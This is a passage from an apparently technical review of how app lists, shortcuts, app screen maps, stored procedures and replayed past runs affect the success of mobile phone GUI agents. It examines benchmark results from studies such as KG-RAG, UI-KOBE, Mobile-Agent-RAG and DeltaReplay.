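LocalRAG has no information about the steps inside an app, so it can't do much about a message that the agent types but doesn't send. A Google Play description of Messages might mention group chats and photo sharing, but it won't mention that this screen needs a tap on the paper-plane icon. Once Messages is open, MobileRAG relies on text recognition, icon detection and the backbone model, much like Mobile-Agent-E. MemRAG might supply the missing step if it has stored a similar run, and *Mobile-Agent-RAG* stores procedures for use inside apps.

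### Is the list necessary, or just the launch command?

LocalRAG combines a list of installed apps, a search that narrows it to three, and a command that opens an app without using the screen. When Loo and colleagues removed LocalRAG, they replaced all three parts with visual perception, so the agent had to find icons on the screen. Their test can't show which part made the difference.

The launch command alone could explain much of it. Mobile-Agent-E also has an action for opening apps, but Wang and colleagues define it to work only from the home or app screen, and only for an app the agent can see there. To switch from Maps to Messages, the agent must first return to the home screen and may have to look through the app menu.

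In *Mobile-Env* (2023), a test environment for phone agents, agents did worse on a set of 34 tasks when they had to start from the home screen than when the right app was already open. They had the most trouble opening the app menu, because they often failed to predict the action it required. They also kept mistaking the Google icon for Gmail. Launching the app directly avoids both problems, although newer models may handle them better anyway.

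Each extra action is another chance for an error. If opening three apps takes eight actions from the screen and three by direct launch, an agent that gets 95% of its actions right will complete the five extra actions without an error in only 77% of runs.

Other agents can launch apps directly without a retriever. The action set in the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, includes a system command for opening an app. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026) uses a prompt that ends with a list of apps and instructs the model to open them by name. MobileRAG-Eval involves only 20 apps, so their names would easily fit in a prompt. Testing MobileRAG with the launch command and a plain list of names would have shown whether the descriptions and the trained retriever add anything.

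They might help more on a phone with many apps, or when an app's name doesn't reveal what it does. Choosing an app can also be difficult in itself. *AppSelectBench* (2025), a Microsoft benchmark, tests this choice separately from operating the app, with more than 100,000 tasks for 100 desktop apps. It accepts any app that could do the job, and one of its settings gives the model a description of each app, much as LocalRAG does. Even the most capable models it tested didn't choose well consistently. However, a retriever that returns only three apps can leave out the right one by ranking it fourth.

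A LocalRAG search takes about 0.005 seconds and an InterRAG search about 0.4 seconds, so neither slows the agent down much compared with an extra call to a large model.

### Shortcuts that go further into an app

Zhao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that bypassing the screen helps. Their benchmark has 139 tasks in 11 Android apps, and they gave agents 88 shortcuts. Most were deep links, which are addresses that open a particular page inside an app. Others called an app's functions directly or ran a short script. In Amazon, for example, one shortcut opens the cart and another opens the search results for a product.

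Each agent ran with and without the shortcuts. The first two agents in the table, T3A and Mobile-Agent-v2, used Gemini 2.5 Pro. T3A reads the UI tree, while Mobile-Agent-v2 works from screenshots.

| Agent or model | Success without shortcuts (%) | Success with shortcuts (%) | Steps without shortcuts | Steps with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 35.2 | 63.3 | 19.3 | 12.9 |
| T3A | 45.3 | 55.4 | 15.8 | 12.8 |
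| GLM-4.5V | 52.6 | 68.3 | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 48.9 | 58.3 | 19.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.9 | 42.5 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 22.8 | 23.7 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| ScaleCUA-32B | 23.1 | 21.6 | 19.2 | 18.9 |

With shortcuts, Mobile-Agent-v2 completed about 88 tasks instead of 49, a much clearer difference than MobileRAG's lead of six. The shortcuts also helped agents that read the screen in different ways, presumably because a direct command doesn't depend on how the agent reads the layout. Every task had at least one usable shortcut by design, so the gains would probably be smaller for ordinary requests. No shortcut could complete a whole task, so the agents still had to combine them with taps and typing.

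Some models couldn't take advantage of the store. ScaleCUA-32B never called a shortcut, so its loss of about two tasks is probably chance. Qwen3-VL-4B called them often, but a third of its calls were redundant, and it took more steps than before. Only 4.8% of GLM-4.5V's calls were redundant.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the useful shortcuts with irrelevant ones in 23 tasks involving more than one app. Qwen3-VL-4B's success rate fell by two-thirds and GLM-4.5V's by 7.7%, which could be a single task. LocalRAG usually gives its model irrelevant options too, since at least two of its three suggestions are wrong when a request needs one particular app. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never chose a wrong app in the 80-task test despite these options, but a small model running on the phone might.

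LocalRAG takes the agent only as far as the screen the app opens on. The deep link in the Amazon example also skips finding the search field, clearing old text, typing the product name and submitting the search, which removes chances for error inside the app. However, someone has to find or build a link for each function, while LocalRAG needs only a description of the app.

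## Do maps of an app's screens help agents choose the right action?

App maps usually raise the share of tasks an agent completes, by roughly 6 to 15 percentage points in most tests and by 26 to 36 in one. An app map is a graph whose nodes are an app's screens and whose edges are the actions that lead from one to another. Unlike LocalRAG's list, it covers what happens after the app has opened. The reason for the gains is less clear, because some agents that use maps also choose from a shorter list of actions, keep extra notes or run a search, and their designers rarely tested these parts separately.

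### Building a map

A program builds a map by exploring the app and recording what each action does. In *Not All Graphs Are Maps* (Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the explorer took up to 1,000 walks per app, each starting from the app's first screen and going at most five steps forward. On about 70% of the walks, it tried the untested controls on a screen one after another, returning to the screen each time, and on the rest it acted at random.

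Exploring an app by trying everything wastes time on advertisements and near-identical list items. In *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model therefore divides each screen into regions. The explorer makes most of its attempts on navigation and functions, few on repetitive content and none on advertisements. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) also concludes that exploration saves actions only when it is guided, for example by a prediction of what the user wants.

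The program must also recognise screens it has already visited. A news feed looks different every time, and without a rule for merging duplicates the map would gain a new node on each visit. Han and colleagues merge screens s and s′ only if a vision-language model judges them equivalent and

|P(s) ∩ P(s′)| / |P(s) ∪ P(s′)| ≥ τ,

where P(s) is the set of positions that the screen's controls occupy in the UI tree, and τ is a threshold. If two visits each show ten controls and share nine of them, the score is 9/11, or 0.82.

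Appearance alone is a poor guide to which screens are the same. *UI-KOBE* (Chai, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) treats the result pages for different searches as one node in its map because they do the same job. It keeps the page for choosing a route's starting point separate from the page for choosing its destination, even though the two look alike.

After each action, the program adds an edge from the starting screen to the screen that followed, labeled with the action. An action that changes something without leaving the screen, such as flipping a switch, becomes an edge from that screen to itself. Finally, a language model describes what each screen is for and what its controls do.

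### A hidden setting

Suppose a user asks an agent to stop an app from sending usage reports. The app's settings have five screens: main settings, Display, Sound, About and Privacy. This is the part of the map that matters, leaving out the controls on Display and Sound:

| Screen | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main settings | Tap "Display" | Opens Display |
| Main settings | Tap "Sound" | Opens Sound |
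| Main settings | Tap "About" | Opens About |
| About | Tap "Check for updates" | Shows a message |
| About | Tap "Legal information" | Opens Privacy |
| Privacy | Tap "Send usage reports" | Turns the reports off |
| Privacy | Tap "Personalised tips" | Turns the tips off |

The main screen has no reference to privacy. Without the map, an agent might look through Display and Sound, find nothing and report that the setting doesn't exist.

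With a map, the agent can search the descriptions of all five screens before it taps anything. In Orsini and colleagues' system, TAG-Nav, an embedding search finds the pages that best match the request. A language model then picks the page that can satisfy the request itself, so it should choose Privacy over About, which only leads there. The prompt would then include something like this:

- Goal: stop the app sending usage reports
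- Route: main settings → About → Privacy
- Hint: Privacy opens from "Legal information" on the About page, not from main settings

The text contains no coordinates, so the model still has to locate "Legal information" itself.

### AppAgent, AutoDroid and GUI-explorer

Language-model agents have used stored app knowledge since 2023. AppAgent explored an app, or learned from a person's demonstration, and wrote notes on what individual elements did. While working on a task, it consulted the notes for the elements on the current screen. So in the example, a note on "Legal information" would help only after the agent had opened About.

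AutoDroid, also from 2023, explored apps automatically and recorded the results as a graph. It used the graph to simulate tasks and gave its model hints about individual controls. Later designs kept the graph but changed what information the agent gets from it.

*GUI-explorer* (Xie, Shao and colleagues, 2025) made exploration more purposeful by having the agent generate its own goals from screenshots and the app's structure. The agent learns what a control does by comparing the screens before and after an action, and retrieves this knowledge when the control appears again. None of this requires training a model.

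Later papers often compare their agents with GUI-explorer, but a newer agent can beat its score without having a better map. Chai and colleagues list GUI-explorer at 47.4% on AndroidWorld with GPT-4o, as do Qin, Yue and colleagues (2026) in *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent*. Qwen3.5-4B, a small newer model, scores 58.6% on the same benchmark without a map.

### KG-RAG: finding the paths in advance

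*KG-RAG* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns a map into a searchable collection of paths before any user makes a request. A vision-language model generates possible user goals for each recorded screen. A language model then divides each goal into milestones, and a search through the map looks for paths that reach them.

To score a path, the language model estimates the probability that it completes 0, 1, 2 or more milestones. The most probable number is the path's main score. Ties go to the path whose probabilities come closest to falling in order from the most milestones to none. For an intent with two milestones, the ideal order is 2, 1, 0. If a path's most probable outcome is 2 milestones, then 0, then 1, its tie-break score is

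−[(2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)²] = −2,

while a path in the ideal order scores 0.

The system stores a short description of each successful path under its intent. When a user makes a request, the system finds the intents with the highest cosine similarity to the request and puts their paths in the prompt. These paths come from exploring the app rather than from tasks an agent has completed for a user.

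The main test used DroidTask, which has 162 tasks in 12 fairly simple English-language apps, such as a clock, a dialler and a file manager. The baseline was AutoDroid. Guan and colleagues also tested KG-RAG on their own set of 150 tasks for HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, by adding it to two agents that had no maps.

| Test | Success (%) | Decision accuracy (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidTask, GPT-4: AutoDroid → KG-RAG | 66.9 → 75.8 | 76.5 → 84.6 | 4.5 → 4.1 |
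| DroidTask, Qwen2-VL-72B: AutoDroid → KG-RAG | 62.8 → 70.5 | 71.6 → 80.2 | 8.7 → 7.9 |
| HarmonyOS, Mobile-Agent-v2: no map → KG-RAG | 41.9 → 55.4 | 64.2 → 77.4 | 4.6 → 4.2 |
| HarmonyOS, UI-TARS: no map → KG-RAG | 61.4 → 70.9 | 71.0 → 85.5 | 4.4 → 4.0 |

Guan and colleagues describe the first result as an "8.9% improvement" in success and 8.1% in decision accuracy. Both figures are percentage points, equivalent to relative gains of about 13% and 10%. The agent also took about 9% fewer steps. The paper is inconsistent in how it reports gains, since a later table gives the relative gain, "+75%", for a rise from 40% to 70%.

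AutoDroid also has a map, so the 8.9-point difference measures the benefit of using a map differently. The HarmonyOS tests are better evidence that having a map helps. With a map, success in those tests rose by 13.5 points for Mobile-Agent-v2 and 9.5 points for UI-TARS.

"Decision accuracy" probably counts tasks rather than steps. Guan and colleagues define it as the correctness of the agent's decisions, but the DroidTask figures for individual apps all look like fractions of the number of tasks, such as 14 out of 15 for AutoDroid in the dialler app and 13 out of 16 for KG-RAG in the calendar. If the measure does count tasks, several wrong taps in one task would lower it no more than a single wrong tap.

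A map's quality also depends on the models that build it. In Guan and colleagues' tests on Chinese apps, UI-TARS completed 67.0% of tasks with paths from the weakest pair of models and 78.3% with paths from the strongest.

### UI-KOBE: choosing from known actions

KG-RAG gives the model a whole path to interpret. UI-KOBE instead asks a small model to make one limited choice at a time.

At each step, the agent compares the current screenshot with those in the map, and the model either picks the matching node or rejects them all. If it picks one, it gets a list of the actions recorded for that node, with the expected result of each. On the About page in the earlier example, the list would contain checking for updates and opening Privacy. The model can also declare the task finished or propose an action that isn't on the list. Once the model has chosen, a separate stage finds the target on the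 screen and taps it. If no node matches, the agent plans its next step from the screenshot as usual.

Chai and colleagues tested maps of apps' screens on AndroidWorld and on A3, a benchmark that uses live online apps. The baseline was the same model working directly from screenshots.

| Model | AndroidWorld, no map (%) | AndroidWorld, UI-KOBE (%) | A3, no map (%) | A3, UI-KOBE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
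| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6 | 70.7 | 26 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.8 | 72.4 | 31 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 66.8 | 77.6 | 52 | 78 |

On both benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model with UI-KOBE outperformed the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-Plus without it. On A3, UI-KOBE more than doubled the smaller model's success rate, raising it by 35 percentage points. It also increased the share of the tasks' essential states that the model reached from 43.7% to 71.5%, so the model missed about half as many. Chai and colleagues don't report step accuracy or the number of steps, so it isn't clear whether the agent made fewer wrong taps or recovered from more of them.

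Some of the remaining failures began during exploration. The explorer sometimes tapped an element next to the intended one, so the map recorded the result under the wrong action. Other maps lacked an action the task required. In one such case, Qwen3.5-4B chose a wrong action and reached the wrong screen, while the two larger models found the right action and continued.

### Executable Agentic Memory: extracting the whole path

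Qin and colleagues' agent, Executable Agentic Memory, leaves even less of the planning to the language model. It searches the map for a complete path before it takes any action on the phone.

To build the map, GPT-4o works towards a task by proposing smaller goals. After each one, it decides whether to continue, go back or stop. The program then finds pairs of actions that often occur together, such as tapping a search box and typing in it, and stores each pair as one action. It repeats this until no pair is common enough to store, so some stored actions are several steps long.

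A small model, fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-3B, estimates how promising each action is. The value Q(s, a) is the probability of completing the task if the agent takes action a on screen s and then acts at random:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/|A(s′)|) Σ Q(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next screen, A(s′) is the set of actions available there, and the sum runs over those actions. The reward r is 1 if action a completes the task and 0 otherwise, and the sum is zero when the attempt ends.

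In the settings example, suppose an attempt ends once the agent flips a switch or checks for updates. On the Privacy page, the usage-reports switch has a value of 1 and the tips switch has a value of 0, so tapping "Legal information" to get there has their average value, 1/2. "Check for updates" has a value of 0, so tapping "About" on the main screen has a value of 1/4. Display and Sound have values of 0, so the agent chooses About. Choosing the action with the highest value always works when the values are exact, because any action with a value above zero can still lead to the goal.

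The model's estimates aren't exact, so the agent also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many paths on the map. At each screen it prefers the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where N(s) counts the search's visits to the screen, N(s, a) counts how often it has tried the action there, and c sets how strongly it favours actions it has rarely tried. A large cloud model then checks the best paths once and fills in details such as names. UI-TARS-2B, a small phone-agent model, carries out the plan.

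Qin and colleagues compared success rates on AndroidWorld, MobileMiniWob++ (92 small web tasks), and a version of DroidTask with 158 tasks in 13 apps.

| Agent | AndroidWorld (%) | MobileMiniWob++ (%) | DroidTask (%) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2B | 6.9 | 31.5 | 34.8 | 6.0 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 33.0 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 8.8 |
| M3A with GPT-4o | 40.5 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 16.9 |
| GUI-explorer with GPT-4o | 47.4 | 80.4 | 88.0 | 66.4 |
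| AppAgentX with GPT-4o | 62.5 | 72.8 | 88.6 | 16.0 |
| Executable Agentic Memory | 52.6 | 76.1 | 86.1 | 2.8 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 19.6%" on AndroidWorld is a gain of 19.6 percentage points over UI-TARS-7B, or 59% in relative terms. UI-TARS-7B has no map and isn't part of the new agent. Executable Agentic Memory's main advantage over other agents that store app knowledge is speed. GUI-explorer beat it on two of the three benchmarks but took about 24 times as long per step and used nearly nine times as many tokens. AppAgentX, which reuses sequences of actions from earlier runs, also beat it on two benchmarks. Qin and colleagues don't report step accuracy or the number of steps per task.

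### Knowledge or a shorter list?

A short list of actions can help a model even if the model learns nothing about the app from it. UI-KOBE's maps average 54 screens and 226 edges, or about four known actions per screen. The two general options bring the total to about six. If a screen has 25 things to tap, a model guessing at random would pick the right action 4% of the time from the screen and, if that action is on the list, 17% of the time from the list. The list also makes it harder for the model to act on a hallucinated element.

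Unlike the baseline, UI-KOBE's agent also keeps notes on completed actions and useful facts. Chai and colleagues didn't separately test the effects of the list, the notes and the knowledge of where actions lead. A useful test would be to give the model the same list without the expected results. If success stayed at 70.7%, the shorter list or the notes would explain the gain better than knowledge of where actions lead.

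Executable Agentic Memory has a similar problem. Its AndroidWorld success rate rose by about 16 points when Qin and colleagues used the same kind of map but increased the number of search rounds from 10 to 50. Much of its performance therefore depends on how well it searches.

TAG-Nav allows a cleaner test of whether app knowledge helps, because it adds text to the prompt and leaves the model free to take any action. Orsini and colleagues used 84 tasks in six apps, including Google Maps, Amazon and YouTube. The agent only had to reach the right page, such as the list of past orders, and people judged whether it had. The researchers tested the agent without a map and with maps made by random exploration, their automatic explorer and manual exploration.

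| Map | UI-TARS-1.5-7B, tasks completed | Qwen-VL-Max, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 50 |
| Random | 54 | 54 |
| Automatic | 49 | 60 |
| Manual | 59 | 56 |

Every map helped, but only the manual map's gain with UI-TARS was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). With UI-TARS, the random map helped more than the automatic one. In some apps, the random and manual tests mistakenly used a map from another condition, but all the gains remained positive when those apps were excluded. The tasks also stop before the final action, so they don't test whether a map helps an agent remember a last step such as pressing Send.

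Clear routes seemed to matter more than finding the right page. When Orsini and colleagues kept the pages their system had retrieved but replaced its routes with manual ones, the number of tasks Qwen-VL-Max completed rose from 60 to 67. When they supplied the right pages but kept the automatic routes, it completed 59. Yet of 48 failures they labelled, 22 came from retrieving the wrong page. In one, the request was for saved payment cards on Amazon, but the system sent the agent to the shopping lists. Retrieving the right page may not be enough if the route to it is still confusing.

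Some of the benefit may not require a map. In a test on 80 of the tasks, UI-TARS completed 35 with no help, 41 with a short handwritten manual for each app, and 39 with TAG-Nav's full record. The manuals gave general guidance but no routes to particular pages. UI-TARS completed the most tasks, 44, when given only the transition hints from TAG-Nav's records. None of these results differed from the result with no help by a statistically significant amount.

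### What exploration misses

Automatic explorers have trouble with anything that depends on who is using the app. Han and colleagues consider login states and personalised content largely beyond what these explorers can reach. Guan and colleagues tested KG-RAG only in apps where nobody had logged in, so the results don't cover past orders, private messages or account settings. Orsini and colleagues used test accounts and recommend that users build new maps under their own accounts when the account's state matters. Such maps can contain screenshots of private information.

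Even after TAG-Nav's explorer took 12,935 forward actions across the six apps, its maps contained the required page for only 55 of the 84 tasks. The Amazon map had 257 nodes and covered eight of its 17 tasks, while the Settings map had only 84 nodes and covered seven of nine.

Exploring one app with UI-KOBE costs a modest $6.20 on average, but mapping 50 apps at that rate would cost about $310. Chai and colleagues report the time per app as 3.2 hours in a table and 6.4 hours in the text, so 50 apps would take 160 to 320 hours. Developers could share maps between users, but only for screens that are the same for everyone, and they would have to update the maps as the apps change.

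More exploration eventually stops raising the success rate. In Guan and colleagues' test on Weibo, a Chinese social network, the success rate was 40% without KG-RAG, 50% after one hour of exploration, 60% after two and 70% after four. Another four hours didn't raise it further, though the average number of steps fell from 4.5 to 3.75. The success rates are all multiples of ten, so the test may have had only ten tasks.

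In all these studies, the agents were tested in apps they had already explored. That is reasonable if a phone can map its own apps, but the results don't show how an agent would do in an app it hasn't mapped. Using the test tasks themselves during exploration would be a more serious problem. Orsini and colleagues built their maps before their system received any test instructions, and Chai and colleagues explored without particular tasks in mind. Executable Agentic Memory's exploration starts from task goals, and Qin and colleagues don't say whether they kept these separate from the test tasks. If they didn't, the map could have contained a successful path for a task before the test began.

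## Do stored instructions and past runs help agents complete every step?

A stored procedure lists the steps of a task in order, so it can show that the café errand has to end with a tap on the paper-plane icon in Messages. An app map can show that the icon sends the text, but not that the errand requires tapping it. Agents with stored procedures usually complete more of a task, at least when the procedure closely matches the new request. It is less clear whether they skip fewer steps, because the main studies don't count omissions.

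### MobileGPT's reusable sub-tasks

Lee, Wasi and colleagues (2024) built MobileGPT, an agent that stores its runs as sequences of sub-tasks, such as finding a contact or sending a message. The first time the agent does a task, its model picks one sub-task at a time and works out the taps for each. The agent then stores the run under a general name, such as "send message" for "send a message to Bob", and replaces details such as "Bob" with blanks.

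If the user later wants to message Alice, the agent fills in the blanks and replays the sub-tasks in order. The model no longer decides what comes next, so it can't skip pressing Send if the stored run includes that step. If the request leaves out the message text, the agent asks the user for it. Tasks can also share sub-tasks, so a run that messages Bob helps the agent open a chat with Alex. MobileRAG's MemRAG, by contrast, compares whole requests.

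Memory alone made MobileGPT faster but no more accurate. It completed 82.5% of 80 tasks both on the first attempt and when it repeated them from memory. A run counted as successful if it reached the task's final screen, so some runs may have passed even though the agent failed to press a button on that screen.

In a second test, people corrected the failed runs before the agent stored them. In Gmail, for example, a person showed the agent which of two identical-looking "More options" buttons to press. The agent then completed 79 of the 80 tasks with new details. Recalling a task took 62.5% less time and cost 68.8% less than doing it with an agent that had no memory but used the same prompts.

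### Plans for one component, examples for another

*Mobile-Agent-RAG*, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, relies on human-checked records from the start. Its agent keeps the design of Mobile-Agent-E, in which a Manager plans and an Operator chooses the taps, and adds a separate store of records for each.

The Manager's store pairs requests with the steps a person took on a real phone. For each request, the researchers kept the shortest sequence that reliably worked. When a new task begins, an embedding search finds the three most similar requests, and the Manager uses their steps as examples for its plan. For instance, the steps stored for finding a hotpot restaurant near a university start with a search in Maps and end with typing the address and rating into a new note. An agent that plans from this example is less likely to stop once it has found the restaurant.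 However, the Manager receives the examples only when it writes its first plan. Later revisions use the old plan, the agent's notes and any recent errors.

The Operator's store has a separate section for each app. Each entry holds a subtask, a screenshot and the action that worked there. Before an action, another embedding search finds the entry for that app whose subtask is most similar to the current one. The search doesn't use the screenshots, so the example it finds may come from a screen with a different layout. A stored tap includes its old coordinates, and the model has to locate the target on the current screen.

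The agent produced the Operator's entries itself while people corrected its mistakes. There are 167 entries for eight apps, including 28 for Maps and only five for Notes, although every task in the benchmark ends in Notes. Building both stores took about five hours and $74.25 in model fees.

### Results with three models

The researchers compared their agent with Mobile-Agent-E and its "Evo" version, which learns from its own earlier runs. They measured completion with a checklist of eight items for each two-app task and ten for each three-app task.

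| Model and agent | Correct actions (%) | Checklist completed (%) | Success (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mobile-Agent-E | 74.1 | 58.3 | 48 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Evo | 77.2 | 61.2 | 56 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mobile-Agent-RAG | 90.1 | 75.7 | 76 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4o, Mobile-Agent-E | 81.5 | 67.0 | 60 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o, Evo | 85.6 | 73.3 | 76 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o, Mobile-Agent-RAG | 88.4 | 79.1 | 84 | 18.4 |
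| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mobile-Agent-E | 91.0 | 72.3 | 60 | 17.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Evo | 91.3 | 76.7 | 72 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mobile-Agent-RAG | 92.7 | 79.6 | 84 | 18.7 |

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the weakest of the three models here, the stores greatly improved the agent's choice of actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already chose actions well, and its accuracy rose by only 1.7 points, but its success rate rose by 24 points.

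The paper's headline figure, an 11.0% improvement in completion, matches the relative gain over the Evo version. Average completion across the three models rose from 70.4% to 78.1%, a gain of 7.7 percentage points.

*Mobile-Agent-RAG* counts a run as successful if it ends within 30 steps and the agent neither wrongly judges the task complete nor repeats an action more than five times in a row. The agent doesn't have to complete the whole checklist. With Claude, 84% of runs succeeded, but average completion was 79.6%. If every successful run had been complete, the average would have been at least 84%, so some successful runs must have missed items. These success rates therefore aren't comparable with AndroidWorld's, where a script checks the result.

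Most of the gain came from harder tasks. With Gemini, successes rose from 8 to 9 out of 10 on simple tasks, which involve searching and summarising, and from 4 to 10 out of 15 on more complex tasks, such as shopping or planning a trip.

With only 25 test tasks, chance could explain much of the difference for any one model. An exact test that treats the runs as independent gives p ≈ 0.08 for Gemini's seven extra successes and p ≈ 0.11 for Claude's six. A paired test could give values as low as 0.02 and 0.03, but it requires results for each task, and the paper reports only totals. Chance is a less likely explanation because all three models improved, although their results are not fully independent because they attempted the same tasks.

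### What each store adds

The researchers also removed the stores one at a time. Without the Operator's store, the agent made more wrong and repeated actions, which lowered its accuracy and success rate. Without the Manager's store, even its best trials completed less of the checklist. The paper concludes that good plans raise the limit on how much the agent can complete, but the agent must act accurately to benefit from them.

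The paper groups failures by which condition for success the agent broke: it ran out of steps, wrongly declared the task complete, or repeated an action too often. It attributes more concise strategies to the Manager's store and fewer repeated errors to the Operator's. Its discussion doesn't address whether either store reduced false declarations of completion, the failure that matters most when an agent leaves a message unsent.

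Two components that don't use retrieval had large effects. With Gemini, the full agent succeeded on 76% of tasks, compared with 20% without the note-taking component and 24% without the Action Reflector, which checks each action. Both are well below the 48% for Mobile-Agent-E, which has these components but no stores. Most of the tasks end with the agent writing down something it found earlier, such as a café's name. A stored plan can remind the agent to type the name, but the agent still needs a note of the name itself.

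The complete agent is slow. A full cycle of planning, acting and checking takes about 39 seconds, so a typical task of 18.8 steps takes about 12 minutes.

### How similar were the stored and tested tasks?

The planner's examples and the test tasks come from the same 50-task benchmark. According to the appendix, the researchers built the stores from the first half of each of five categories and tested on the other half. This gives 25 tasks for each, which is consistent with success rates that change in steps of four percentage points.

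The appendix gives the size of the Manager's store as 25 entries in one place and 50 in another. According to the passage that gives 50, the entries came from the 25 training tasks, so there may have been two per task, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. If the store covered all 50 tasks, it would have contained human-written solutions to the test tasks.

Even with a clean split, many test tasks closely resemble stored ones:

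| Stored task | Test task |
|---|---|
| Find a speaker under $100 on Walmart, watch YouTube reviews and note the pros and cons | Find an ergonomic chair under $120 on Walmart, watch YouTube reviews and note the pros and cons |
| Find three popular vloggers and summarise what makes their videos engaging | Find three creators of YouTube Shorts and summarise what makes their content engaging |
| Find a hotel in Seoul near cultural landmarks and note nearby attractions | Find a top-rated hotel in Boston within a budget and note nearby attractions |
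| Compare two nearby breakfast buffets and write the result in Notes | Choose the best-rated vegan breakfast place nearby and write a short review in Notes |

The similarity is deliberate, as the researchers argue that small changes in content test whether an agent can adapt a procedure and stop it from relying on memorisation. This is a reasonable test of how well an agent would serve someone who often makes similar requests. But it doesn't show whether the stores help with a new kind of task or an unfamiliar app, since all eight apps appear in the stored half.

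Every task ends with writing the findings in Notes, which also makes it hard to tell how much the detailed plans contribute. One general instruction to write the findings there would remind an agent of this last stage. Giving Mobile-Agent-E that instruction would have shown how much of the gain requires retrieval.

### Can an agent follow a complete plan?

An agent can fail to finish a task even when its plan lists every necessary step. *PGGA*, an Amazon study by Hsiung, Chen and colleagues, tested this on 57 iPhone settings tasks with 241 steps in total. Models received the request alone, the request with a plan that GPT-5.4 wrote after searching the web, or the request with an "expert" plan based on the correct sequence of actions.

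The expert plan for changing the phone's language to Spanish is to tap Settings, General, Language & Region, Add Language, Español and Use Spanish. The last tap confirms the change, so skipping it would be much like writing a message and not sending it.

| Model | Success with request only (%) | Success with retrieved plan (%) | Success with expert plan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
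| GTA1-7B | 0.0 | 29.8 | 45.6 |
| PGGA-2B | 7.0 | 19.3 | 54.4 |

PGGA-2B is a version of ShowUI-2B trained on website tasks with written plans. The original model gained almost nothing from plans, so an agent may need training or a more capable model to use them.

The expert plans specify which item to tap at each step, so results with them indicate the most that a perfect plan could achieve. Even with these plans, PGGA-2B failed nearly half the tasks. It got 88.4% of individual steps right, and compounding that rate over an average of 4.2 steps predicts about 59% success, close to the measured 54.4%. Most of the remaining errors came from failing to find the right element on the screen, although PGGA-2B picked the right one 91.3% of the time with expert plans, up from 57.3% with the request alone.

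Hsiung and colleagues also measured whether models chose the right type of action, such as tapping or scrolling. Without a plan, GTA1-7B scored 98.8% on this measure but completed no tasks. To complete a task, a model also needs to know what to tap.

Retrieved plans were much less effective than expert ones. GTA1-7B benefited more from retrieved plans than PGGA-2B did, apparently because it was better at ignoring or correcting bad instructions.

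### Reusing only the steps that fit

Past runs have a similar problem, because they rarely match a new task exactly. *DeltaReplay* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that decides how to use each recorded step separately. It can replay the step, change its details, or ignore the record and let the agent decide.

Suppose a stored run texts "Running late" to Anna, and the new request is to text "I'm outside" to Mike. DeltaReplay compares the two requests word by word to find what has changed, then treats the steps like this:

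| Recorded step | What DeltaReplay does |
|---|---|
| Open Messages | Replays it |
| Tap "Anna" | Looks for "Mike" and taps that |
| Type "Running late" | Types "I'm outside" |
| Tap Send | Replays it |

In the café errand, the request doesn't contain the café's name, so the agent has to write the message itself. If its action matches the next recorded step, DeltaReplay moves on to the step after it and can replay the tap on Send. This could keep the message from going unsent even when the agent had to work out part of the task on its own. DeltaReplay also treats the old run's decision to finish as specific to the old task, which should make the agent less likely to stop too early.

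Bai and colleagues stored 42 successful runs and tested Qwen3.8-Flash on 116 AndroidWorld tasks. They compared DeltaReplay with the same model without memory and with two agents that put information from the stored runs into the prompt. One of these agents added similar records directly, and the other was adapted from GUI-explorer.

| Closest stored run | Tasks | No memory (%) | Records in prompt (%) | GUI-explorer (%) | DeltaReplay (%) |
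|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 20 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| Same task with different details | 22 | 63.6 | 77.3 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Other tasks in the same app | 48 | 39.6 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 41.7 |
| None for that app | 26 | 30.8 | 11.5 | 23.1 | 34.6 |
| All tasks | 116 | 49.1 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 56.9 |

On the 42 tasks in the first two rows, DeltaReplay completed eight that the agent without memory failed, and failed one that the agent without memory completed (p = 0.039). It leads by only one task in each of the next two rows, which Bai and colleagues regard as normal variation between runs. Simply putting records in the prompt helped when only the details differed, but hurt when the records came from other tasks.

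Careful matching greatly increased the number of tasks completed. On the 22 tasks whose details differed from the old run, copying that run exactly completed only two, because it entered the old names and values. A version that had to use any stored step it found, without checking the screen, completed ten. The full version completed 19.

Bai and colleagues summarise the trade-off with a lower bound on the average benefit per step:

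benefit ≥ pg − δ.

Here p is the share of steps where the program accepts a correct match, g is the average gain from those matches, and δ is the share of steps where it accepts a wrong one. The value of a step ranges from 0 to 1. If the program accepts correct matches on 30% of steps with an average gain of 0.1, the bound is positive only if it accepts wrong matches on fewer than 3%. In practice, the net gain can stay positive with more wrong matches than that, because the formula assumes that each one does the greatest possible damage.

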